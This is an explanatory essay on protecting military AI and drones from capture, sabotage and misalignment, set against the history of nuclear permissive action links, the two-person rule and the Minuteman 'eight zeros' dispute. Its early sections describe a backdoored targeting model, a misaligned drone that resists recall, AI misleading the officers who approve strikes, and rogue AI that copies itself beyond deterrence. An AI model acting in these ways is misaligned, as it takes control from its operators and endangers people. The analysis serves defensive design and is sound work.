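# Designing military AI systems to resist capture or subversion by rogue software

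## What it means for a military system to be taken over

Armed forces use software to gather information, choose targets, pass orders and, increasingly, steer and fire weapons. Such a system has been taken over when the people entitled to command it no longer decide what it does. An enemy, a thief or the software itself may be responsible. Software is rogue when it acts against the wishes of those entitled to command it. Rogue software includes malicious code, AI models that somebody has tampered with, and misaligned AI, which pursues ends its developers and operators did not intend. Command systems can be taken over as well as weapons. These are the people, networks and software through which a military gathers information, makes decisions and sends orders.

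Nuclear weapons posed an earlier form of the problem. They had to work when the President ordered their use and be unusable by anyone without authority. The US Department of Defense has had standards for this since 1960.

### Three ways to lose control of a group of drones

Suppose operators on the ground send orders over a command network to twenty armed drones. Each drone carries an AI model that recognises objects and helps to steer. It accepts an order only if the order comes with valid credentials, such as a code or cryptographic key that shows the sender is authorised to give it.

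Capture occurs when an unauthorised party gains the power to direct a weapon or command system, for example by breaking into the network and issuing orders. An outsider starts without valid credentials, so the obvious defence is to check credentials. This defence fails if the outsider steals valid credentials, because the check accepts them no matter who uses them.

A military system can be subverted, or made to work against its operators while seeming to serve them, without anyone breaking into it. Months before delivery, someone at a supplier could alter the recognition model so that it performs well in trials but goes wrong under conditions the saboteur chooses. Engineers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes much current military use of AI, warns that weaknesses in the AI supply chain can let intruders change a model's data and its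 parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An altered model has valid credentials from the first day because the military accepted and installed it. Checking who is sending orders doesn't prevent this kind of sabotage, since the saboteur never has to send any.

A system may also be taken over without an enemy. For example, developers might train a model to destroy vehicles, and it might learn to pursue that goal in ways they did not foresee, so that it treats an order to return as an obstacle. Like the sabotaged model, it has valid credentials, but it is also exactly the software that the operators meant to install. Securing the command link against unauthorized senders would not stop this model, because it is an authorized sender.

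Rogue software can also exploit valid credentials by misleading the person who holds them. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes how AI systems could sway their overseers, for instance by leading a tester to draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment. It lists military decision support and autonomous weapons among five settings where such influence is especially dire. In the drone example, the model might present a misleading picture of a convoy to the officer on duty, who might then approve the strike with a genuine code and pass every identity check. Requiring a human to approve each attack therefore offers less protection than it appears to if the human's only view of the target comes from the software under suspicion.

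These cases could look alike from the ground, since in each the drones attack something they should have left alone, but the remedies differ. New keys may shut out an intruder, but they don't remove a sabotaged model. A clean copy of the model from a trusted supplier won't help if the fault comes from how the developers trained the original.

### Safety, security and use control

Nuclear officials divide what they call "surety" into safety, security and use control, and the same distinctions apply to the drones. Safety means preventing accidents, such as a warhead exploding when its drone crashes on its own airfield. Security means preventing theft, tampering and sabotage, for example by an intruder in the hangar. Use control concerns the decision to fire. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the instruction that governs the field, defines it as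 the measures that allow authorized use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use.

A weapon can meet one requirement but fail another. A drone that never explodes by accident and is kept behind three fences still fails at use control if its own software picks a target that no commander approved.

Use control must permit authorised use and prevent all other use. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* states that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule. Its two requirements conflict, because whatever blocks an unauthorised user can also delay an authorised one. If the twenty drones need a new authorisation before each attack, an enemy can disarm them by jamming the network. If they don't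 need one, they will keep attacking after their operators have lost the means to stop them.

For accidents, the handbook specifies how close to "never" a design must come. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident. The chapter gives no such figure for deliberate misuse, which is reasonable because a saboteur looks for the weak point rather than striking at random, as lightning does. The 2024 instruction's glossary defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance.

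The same instruction brought software into the nuclear standards. In the Department of Defense's announcement of the change, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the official Deborah Rosenblum said that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. One of the four standards now requires measures against unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means", and the instruction also assigns work on supply chain risk, so intruders and saboteurs are both covered. The definition of deliberate unauthorised use begins from "deliberate malevolent acts", and a separate standard deals with inadvertent arming and launch. A misaligned AI that purposefully does something nobody wanted fits neither description well.

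### How far AI has entered weapons and command

By December 2026, AI had spread much further into American command systems than into American weapons. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), by a former Army aviation officer, describes most military AI as narrow software that helps people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. The main example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges data streams for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system's users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, and that officials credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran.

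The pace of target processing matters for any scheme that relies on human judgement. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision raised the rate from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer tool that relies on software agents, which carry out chains of actions on their own.

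Autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them, are less common. Steckler finds that the vast majority of uncrewed systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine are far from autonomous, and that most of the small attack drones depend on their pilots' skill. But some drones are becoming more autonomous. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior US officer, said in a September speech that some drones in Ukraine now use computer vision to keep heading for a target after their links are cut, according to Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*.

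Militaries have a sound reason to make drones more autonomous, because a drone that navigates and decides for itself gives an enemy far less to jam or deceive with false signals. But autonomy also leaves more of the decision to the model on board, which makes a sabotaged or misaligned model harder to call back. It therefore reduces the threat from intruders but increases the threats from sabotage and misalignment, and public discussion of jamming usually mentions only the benefit.

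*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the services. The command is still a plan. Vincent obtained a 30 November memo that sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A new unified command needs authority from Congress. The start-up money depends on a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in late October, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* put the fiscal 2027 request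 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, at $55 billion, compared with $225 million a year earlier.

Senior officers know that these systems need protection. At Vanderbilt University in April 2026, Caine said that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do" and that the joint force was doing a lot of thinking about the subject. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* summarises the worry, in the reporter's words rather than Caine's, as manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and unintended behaviour, which comes close to the three drone cases. Caine's concrete proposal was to "write better contracts" that share risk between the government and the companies whose software it buys.

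Outsiders can check little of this. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains that Congress and the public often don't have access to even basic facts about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe they are.

### An adversary that threats may not reach

States protect much of what they value by threatening to punish whoever attacks it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that this may not work against a powerful AI outside human control, which they call "a novel class of threat actor". They wrote the paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Deterrence, they reason, needs an adversary who recognizes a threat, weighs the consequences and changes course to avoid punishment. A highly capable AI that seeks to preserve itself is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it can copy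 itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect.

Much of this is speculative and is worded that way. Such an AI "could" become a threat actor, it "might" be impossible to deter, and its emergence may be "unlikely in the near term". The cited evidence consists of a 2023 survey of AI deception, a 2024 report on persuasion experiments, a British benchmark for self-replication from April 2025, and the safety policies of two AI companies. These sources cover separate abilities or possible future harms, and none documents a single system that combined the abilities, escaped and held out against a state. Models have since become far more capable, which makes "unlikely in the near term" less certain, but greater capability alone does not show that such a system has existed.

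The reasoning also has a gap. An AI that wants to preserve itself has something to lose, so in principle somebody could threaten to switch it off. That threat would be empty if the AI could survive in copies running on computers that nobody can find or reach. The argument therefore depends less on the AI's strange motives than on its ability to replicate and supply itself, which is the part with the least evidence.

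Generous and colleagues call for disciplined monitoring (including an isolated machine for studying rogue AI), teams and resources prepared in advance, and more secrecy. Developers now train AI on public accounts of the methods meant to detect malicious behaviour. Generous and colleagues compare this to giving an adversary the war plans.

Drones need fuel, munitions and somewhere to land, which gives people physical ways to limit what a captured drone can do. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticizes military ethicists for paying too little attention to loss of control, but accepts that physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm even on platforms that carry strategic weapons. The practical task for drone designers is to work out in advance which harmful actions they can make impossible, or at least slow.

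### Why the comparison is with nuclear weapons

Nuclear use control was built to answer that question. A permissive action link, the coded lock in or attached to some nuclear weapons, blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. It works the same way whether the person without the code is a terrorist, a mutinous ally or a madman, and it does not depend on anyone's fear of punishment. The nuclear services never relied on locks alone. Their two-person rule requires at least two certified people, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorised act by the other, whenever anyone has access to a weapon. The Department of Defense also has a special category of secrets about how a weapon might be vulnerable to deliberate unauthorised detonation, and it bars staff with access to them from serving on a two-person team that could reach a weapon. These rules apply to people who hold valid credentials,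 so they are relevant to the sabotaged drone and the misaligned drone as well as to the intruder.

Unlike an AI system, a warhead does not reason, so it cannot behave well just because it is being inspected or persuade its guards to enter the code. Its designers can also keep the signal that shows human intent outside the weapon. The Department of Defense says that in modern American warheads, one of the switches that isolate the firing system responds only to a unique signal that a human must enter and that the weapon is not allowed to store. A second switch requires a different signal, in case the first switch has a flaw. An autonomous drone, by contrast, carries the part that chooses the target on board, and if all twenty drones run the same model, they share any flaw in it.

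## Permissive action links: how nuclear weapons were locked

The United States first put coded locks on nuclear weapons because it kept them in Europe and planned for its NATO allies to deliver many of them. In the 1950s it feared a massive Soviet armoured attack on Western Europe and could not, for political reasons, keep enough troops there to stop one, so it relied on nuclear weapons instead. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) gives this background and names the allies as the original reason for the locks, ahead of terrorists, enemy states and rogue American troops. Bellovin, a computer security researcher, has never held a clearance, so his slides draw on declassified papers, laboratory publications and library books.

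### American bombs on allied runways

Allied forces had the aircraft and missiles, while American custodians kept the warheads, as the law required. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* set out the accepted reading of the law, which was that in peacetime the President could not transfer nuclear weapons to allies without a treaty or an agreement that both houses of Congress had approved.

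In late 1960 members of Congress toured the NATO bases and concluded that the division existed mostly on paper. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, described the visit in a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress. Holifield said that the Americans had only "token custody" and that for practical purposes the allies held the weapons. He feared sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments or strong Communist parties.

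The best-known story from these inspections appears in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering. A German or Turkish aircraft stood on the runway, loaded with working nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, asked a sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

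Agnew also suggested a better answer, an electronic device whose master control would stay in American hands. Holifield recalled that it was meant to protect against seizure of the weapons or a "Colonel's Revolt". The weapons laboratories started work at once, and Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, produced prototypes. Agnew showed the committee an early version in which two custodians, each knowing only half of a four-digit code, connected a decoder to the weapon and entered the code. Bellovin gives the device's original name as "Prohibited Action Link", and Holifield was still calling it the "Prescribed Action Link" in 1962.

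The new administration took up the problem quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* shows a presidential memorandum of 6 April 1961 on securing nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. That August, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked for urgent work on custody, deployment and communications. The preliminary answer, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, found the safeguards against accidental detonation adequate, but Kennedy's doubts were about control. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, he wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law" and, with his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way.

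### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). It committed the government to buy them for every nuclear weapon sent or due to be sent to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. The attached memorandum of 29 May, from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, is the best evidence of what officials expected a lock to do.

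Wiesner listed four possible objectives for a lock: stopping a single "psychotic", satisfying the legal and political requirement for American control, preventing American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle, and making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it by force. He wrote that each objective was technically harder than the one before. Existing measures already met the first, at least in part. The available equipment could not fully meet the last, which called for weapons that would destroy themselves if somebody tried to get round the lock. Kennedy therefore bought the first locks knowing they gave incomplete protection against a captor.

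The fear of a deranged American officer comes first on Wiesner's list, as Anderson's chapter says, but the list runs from easy to hard, so that position isn't evidence of the fear's importance. The chapter also treats the order to install the locks as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis happened four months later.

The plan used simple locks. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number, and some bombs would get mechanical combination locks as a stopgap. The plan included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that Wiesner called a particularly difficult problem because it was so small and likely to be so near the front.

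Wiesner's White House memorandum also listed costs for five versions of the programme. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. It would cost $2.9 million and be completed in June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest, which included American forces, weapons based in Britain and naval aircraft on carriers in European waters. It would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964.

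The congressmen who had raised the alarm thought this went too far. They wanted locks where a foreign government or a saboteur might get hold of a weapon. Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that locks on weapons aboard American ships might only cause delay. Holifield also rejected the argument he had heard from White House, Defense and State Department officials that the United States had to treat all NATO forces alike. Lemnitzer agreed that the locks were useful in certain areas but feared that if a headquarters were destroyed, American troops could be left with weapons they could not fire.

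Primary documents show that the conversion was still unfinished in September 1962, although some popular accounts say it was complete by then. In that month Holifield was still discussing a request for $23.3 million to develop and produce the devices. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* dates from March 1963, and The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists an August 1963 paper on a permissive link for Minuteman, a missile based in the United States. According to Bellovin, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and half of all the locks in 1981 were still mechanical combination locks, an older and simpler type.

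### What the lock does

The Department of Defense defines a permissive action link (PAL) as a device meant to "preclude" arming or launch without the right code. The definition covers cables and equipment outside the weapon as well as the switch inside it, but does not specify who knows the code.

Other official documents use weaker wording than "preclude". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists a PAL among the features that "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts, and the Department of Energy's *Use Control* entry refers to "precluding or delaying" a detonation. Delay is very useful when armed guards are on their way. Department of Defense policy requires them to regain control of a lost weapon immediately, by any and all necessary actions, and a lock gives them more time to do it. The delay is much less useful if nobody knows that the weapon is missing.

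Engineers sort PALs into lettered categories. The table follows the reference website Nuclear Weapon Archive and, for the newest type, Bellovin's description. Public lists have no category E.

| Category | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest locks | Mechanical combination | No category letter |
| A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch, mostly retired or replaced by 1987 |
| B | Four digits | Works from the ground or from the aircraft; later versions limit attempts, then lock until reset |
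| C | Six digits | One code; limited attempts, then lockout |
| D | Six digits | Several codes; limited attempts, then lockout |
| F | Twelve digits | Several codes; too many wrong entries disable the weapon |

Early PALs used one code, so a weapon was either locked or open. According to Bellovin, later PALs respond to different arming codes for different groups of weapons, and to other codes that disarm the weapon, test the lock or change its keys. The separate arming codes let a commander open one group and leave the rest locked.

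Lockout makes the "always" side of the always/never rule harder to meet. If a lock permanently disables its weapon after too many wrong codes, the weapon becomes useless to a thief who guesses, but also to a frightened crew that keeps mistyping. The later category B locks stayed locked only until someone reset them. Bellovin reports that recent weapons disable themselves permanently.

Two further devices can put a weapon out of action. A command disablement system lets a person disable essential parts of the warhead without an explosion, for example when a base is about to fall. An active protection system senses attempts to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components. In 1962, Wiesner thought the fourth objective required something close to this. The Department of Defense notes that neither device is on every weapon.

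Long-range forces rely on coded controls in the launch system. The crews of land-based missiles and ballistic missile submarines need a code from outside before they can launch, and bomber crews need one before they can use their bombs or cruise missiles.

### Five guesses in a million

A lock with a six-digit code has one million (10⁶) possible codes, because each digit has ten possible values. This example assumes that the lock allows five attempts.

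A six-digit code has a million possible values. Someone who knows nothing about the code and makes five different guesses therefore has a five in a million chance of opening the lock, or one in 200,000. The chance would be one in 2,000 for a four-digit code and one in 200 billion for a twelve-digit code.

The limit on attempts matters as much as the length of the code. Without a limit, someone who kept guessing would eventually find the code, and extra digits would only delay them.

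But the calculation assumes that the intruder has to guess. An intruder who gets the code by bribing, threatening or deceiving someone entitled to it can open the lock on the first try. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the chance of this is one in a thousand. It would then be 200 times as likely as a lucky guess, and going from six digits to twelve would hardly change the total risk. The calculation also assumes that every code is equally likely, which is false if the people who set the codes choose memorable ones. Finally, it covers only a single lock, but if a group of weapons shares a code, one leak exposes them all.

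### Who holds the codes

The two-person rule works only if both people are reliable. The Department of Defense therefore investigates each candidate's background, evaluates their medical fitness, checks their personnel file and qualifications, and interviews them. It then reviews people periodically and removes those who no longer meet the standard.

NATO applies the same idea to whole chains of command. According to the Department of Defense's 1996 manual, NATO commanders send authority for the mission to the allied unit that will deliver the weapon, while American commanders separately send authority to release it to the American unit that guards it. The custodians hand over the weapon only when a valid order has arrived through both chains. The manual requires the same positive control at high readiness and in war.

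Adding more people helps less than simple multiplication suggests. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the example of a mistake that one person misses one time in ten. Five people checking independently should all miss it only once in 100,000 times. In 2007 five such checks failed together. Ground crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto an aircraft bound for Louisiana. The storage handlers had an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew didn't wait for the inspection to finish, and didn't look at the warheads through the glass portholes. The driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control centre checked them. The navigator didn't look at the wing with the live missiles. The weapons were missing for 36 hours, including nine hours on an unguarded runway.

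The five failures were not independent. Each person could assume that somebody else had looked, and the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist. This was a mistake rather than a plot, and a PAL does not prevent anyone from loading the wrong missile. But the two-person rule also depends on people checking each other, and it weakens in the same way if each trusts the other to have paid attention.

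Managing the codes was hard. Anderson's chapter describes a proposal, made after Kennedy's order, for a single "universal unlock" message that only the President or a lawful successor could give. Somebody then had to turn that message securely into many separate codes, each opening a small batch of weapons. A single code for all weapons was unacceptable because a maintenance technician might learn it. The problem grew when American strategy moved from massive retaliation to measured response, because a President might now want to release only some weapons, such as the nuclear artillery in Germany. Designers needed a one-way method of deriving each weapon's code from the universal code, so that nobody could work backwards from a weapon's code to the universal one.

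The President carries a separate set of codes. Bellovin says that these authenticate the order but do not unlock weapons, and that air force bases hold the PAL codes in encrypted form. Since November 2001 the armed services have had a computerised system, with software from Sandia, for managing the codes and for recoding and locking weapons.

Under central control, an enemy could make the whole arsenal useless by killing the few people with the codes. Anderson's chapter traces secret sharing, a way to split a code among several people, to worries about such a strike in the late 1970s. In its simplest form, the secret code is a point on an axis, a random line runs through that point, and each official gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two surviving officials can draw the line and read off the code where it crosses the axis. One official alone learns nothing about the code,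 because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

### Signals, links and sensors

A PAL is meant to stop people who lack authority from using a weapon. Other safeguards are needed against fires, lightning strikes and air crashes. These also matter for use control, because a weapon that might arm itself by accident is not under anyone's command. Anderson's chapter sums up the American rule as "authorization, environment, intent". The President or a lawful successor must authorise the use, the weapon must sense the right physical conditions, and the officer in command must unambiguously order it.

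A human must enter a unique signal to show intent. Equipment converts the operator's input into a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, which operates a switch called a strong link. A wrong pattern makes the switch lock in its safe position. The Department of Defense requires that the chance of a natural source such as lightning operating a strong link be far below one in a million.

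Unlike a PAL code, this device's 24-bit pattern is not secret, according to Bellovin. Its designers chose it because no conceivable accident is likely to produce it. They had to consider orderly patterns as well as random noise, since accidents can generate both. Because the pattern isn't secret, it can't stop a person who intends to set off the weapon, and Bellovin therefore calls the device a safety system rather than a security system.

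Strong links are the gates in a barrier that keeps stray electricity away from the parts needed for detonation. A severe enough fire, though, would melt or rupture the barrier itself. Designers therefore add weak links, which are components that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fail at relatively low levels of stress. They try to place each weak link beside a strong link, so that both go through the same heat or shock and the weak link fails first, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

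Environmental sensors prevent a weapon from arming unless they detect the conditions expected during delivery. Accelerometers can detect whether a ballistic missile's warhead is leaving and reentering the atmosphere in the predictable way. An artillery shell experiences thousands of times the force of gravity when the gun fires. The Department of Defense counts this as a control measure as well as a safety measure, since it also hinders someone who has a warhead but no means of delivering it properly. It does not stop a unit that has the complete system and fires it in the normal way.

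One weapon, the atomic demolition munition, did not fit the scheme. Ground troops were meant to carry it to its target and set it off with a time fuse, so there was no flight or gun shot to detect. A special container replaced the environmental check.

### What Bellovin infers

The inner workings of PALs are secret, and after long research Bellovin concluded that he still knew nothing definite about them. He drew his principles mainly from the published literature on strong links, assuming that the same laboratories would have thought about both problems in similar ways.

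He noticed first that the engineers concentrated on self-contained mechanisms. They analysed one module in great detail and made sure it could do its job whatever most of the rest of the system did. Computer scientists call the part of a system on which all its security depends the trusted computing base, and they try to keep it small enough to examine thoroughly.

Second, the secret needed to arm the weapon is not stored in the module, so someone who takes the module apart should not find it. This matches the Department of Defense's rule that a weapon may not store the unique signal for human intent.

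Third, the lock has to interrupt something that every weapon of its class needs in order to work. Bellovin advises other designers to find the "One True Mandatory Path" and block it. A warhead has such a path because the physics requires certain things to happen before a nuclear explosion. It is less clear that an armed drone has a path its own software can't bypass, since the software that selects the target may also control the release of the weapon.

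Bellovin says the rest is conjecture. He suggests that a PAL may control one of the strong links or encrypt some of the information the weapon needs to operate. He raises objections to several of his own ideas and finds some evidence that PALs, like strong links, lock up after a wrong input.

In 1993 Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that Kennedy's memorandum had led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s, about a decade before academics published it. In such systems one key can be public while its partner stays secret. Bellovin found nothing in PALs that required this, and thought their codes were too short for it. But he noticed Wiesner's remark that the locks would "deter" unauthorised use by troops. He suggests that officials may have wanted proof of who had ordered a weapon's release, and that the NSA may have invented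 digital signatures to provide it. That one verb is weak evidence, especially as a lock can also deter people by making an attempt look hopeless. Anderson's chapter says that American command systems now use public-key methods, but for a different purpose, deriving codes in one direction only.

### The state that holds the codes

A PAL constrains individuals and military units, but not the state that holds the codes. Only the President can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, and the locks are meant to allow that decision to be carried out as well as to prevent others from making it. They do not test whether the order is wise, lawful or based on true information.

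Below the President, the protection depends on who holds the codes. Wiesner pointed out in 1962 that any level of command could hold the combination, including the American custodian beside the weapon. In an emergency, he added, a headquarters could release the combination to the field and restore the old state of readiness. Once the custodian had the combination, the lock would still stop an ally who seized the weapon, but not the custodian. Taylor noted in a memorandum to Kennedy that the President could also define in advance the circumstances in which an American commander might release weapons.

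According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, the safeguards on later American nuclear forces concentrate on the period before the President authorises any use, and PALs are meant to keep warheads and bombs safe in transit and storage. The article argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, just when controlling escalation matters most.

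## The Minuteman codes: why the military resisted the locks

Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered nuclear weapons in Europe but not missiles based in the United States. The main US-based missile was Minuteman, which two-person crews controlled from underground launch centres. It entered service during the Cuban missile crisis that October, and the force grew to 1,000 under Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense to Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara believed that coded locks kept the crews from launching without authority. Bruce Blair, a former crew member, said that the locks existed but that every crew knew the code. By his account, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles and long-range bombers, kept the code set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this.

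### Eight zeros

A crew could not launch a Minuteman missile until they had "enabled" it by unlocking it electronically. A panel in the launch centre had eight numbered wheels for the enabling code. The crew turned a switch to send the number shown on the wheels, and then turned their launch keys. If the wheels already showed the right number, the crew could unlock the missile without being given the code.

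Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that the locks were normally set to all zeros. Crews following the launch checklist had to make sure that nobody had dialled in another digit by mistake. Blair had recently asked McNamara what he believed about the locks in the 1960s. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential to central control. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged. Who the hell authorized that?"

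According to Blair, SAC resisted the locks because it worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a safeguard that might delay a real order in wartime. He quoted no SAC directive to support this, so the evidence for the motive is his word and what SAC's commanders said elsewhere about readiness.

The Air Force answered ten years later, after press reports revived the story and the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes its reply that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, "as claimed by Dr. Bruce Blair". The mention of Blair suggests that the Air Force meant to reject his whole account. Read narrowly, though, the reply denies only that anyone ever unlocked a missile with eight zeros, and nobody has ever fired a Minuteman in war.

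Blair (2015) responded by citing Air Force documents. In the unclassified technical manual, as amended in June 1973, the instruction for "normal conditions" is to keep the wheels at 00000000. The launch checklist has a step for turning the switch but none for entering a code. A step for inserting an "unlock code" first appears in the manual of March 1978. Blair also quoted SAC's official history for 1977, which describes a programme called Rivet Save that included "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centres. From then on, the crew would receive the code only in the message ordering a launch.

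The SAC history is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because SAC could not have removed the code from the launch centres in 1977 unless it had been there before. The history does not give the digits, but the manual gives them for normal conditions. The checklist makes it unlikely that crews would have changed them before a real launch, and Blair said that he and thousands of other crew members could attest that the wheels stayed at zero throughout.

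There is much less evidence for McNamara's own years in office. He left the Pentagon in 1968, but Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, dates Blair's work as a launch officer to 1972–1974, and the manual page with the zeros dates from 1973. Some accounts say that the code was all zeros from 1962. That looks too early, because in August 1963 the department was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on Minuteman locks, according to the catalogue entry for the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Blair pointed out that no checklist before 1978 mentions an unlock code, but this would also be true of a missile with no lock. McNamara's answer is good evidence of what he believed in 2004, but weaker evidence of what SAC had told him forty years before. Nobody has published an order to set the zeros, so his question about who authorised them remains unanswered.

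### What changed in 1977

Blair gave two different impressions of why the real codes arrived. In the 2004 column he said he had lobbied the Air Force and Congress after leaving the service, and had co-written a 1977 article on terrorist threats to nuclear programmes that called for activating the locks. He then wrote that the locks "were activated in 1977". In 2015 he gave a more mundane reason. SAC wanted to save money by reducing the number of crew members. The remaining crews would have to go on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. That weakened the two-person rule, and SAC needed a technical substitute for the second officer's oversight.

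The official history supports the second explanation. It says the new equipment was meant to prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept". Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* likewise describes Rivet Save as cutting crew numbers by a third, with shorter shifts and one officer resting. Blair's lobbying may have helped, but he cited no document that connects it to the decision. SAC seems to have accepted the lock once it offered something SAC wanted. Officers in Europe had come round for a similar reason, since locked weapons were easier to scatter across many sites in a crisis without losing control of them.

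In *When your security is too secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Bellovin (2025) credits Blair with blowing the whistle. Bellovin was replying to Jon Callas, who had argued that the code was all zeros because availability came first in a system built for mutual destruction. Bellovin added that the coded switches on missiles at home were there to restrain the officers who would launch them, not senior officers, since they had access to the codes anyway.

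If Bellovin is right, the code was useless for its main purpose, because the crews it was supposed to stop all knew it. Two people still had to act together to launch, but Blair said that crews had been breaking the two-person rule for years by sleeping on duty. The safeguards before 1977 therefore depended on the crews' discipline. Blair called the 1977 change the first technical obstacle to an unauthorized launch. Air Force Global Strike Command says the codes for Minuteman III now come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command.

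### The military's case

When the weapons laboratories first offered coded locks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the separate services and the generals commanding SAC and NATO's forces all opposed them. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they thought readiness mattered more.

One worry was that the locks would break. The first locks were development models that the government meant to install in a hurry. Wiesner addressed this objection in the White House memorandum of May 1962 and reported general agreement that such simple equipment would not make the weapons less reliable.

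Wiesner had a weaker answer to the fear that the codes would never arrive. He conceded that a weapon would not work without its code from headquarters, and called this a problem of "communication and management" that could be very simple or very complex. He argued that any headquarters able to send a launch order could send the code by the same route.

That answer assumes that somebody is left to send the order. According to Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Eisenhower issued a directive in May 1957 that authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in set circumstances when there was no time for a presidential decision. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held authority of this kind. Feaver and Geers call it pre-delegation, and they note that a lock can defeat it. Pre-delegation is meant for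 when all contact with political leaders is lost, so a commander who relies on it must already have everything needed to launch. A SAC general could hold the codes himself, but unless they were already set on the wheels, he would have to get them to 100 or so underground crews during a nuclear attack.

SAC also expected to have very little time to respond. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, a later commander of the strategic forces, as saying that official policy was to be able to absorb a first wave of attacks, but the planners never accepted this in practice. They built a system that pushed the President towards launching before the first enemy warhead landed. With only minutes to launch, even a short delay over codes could mean losing missiles in their silos.

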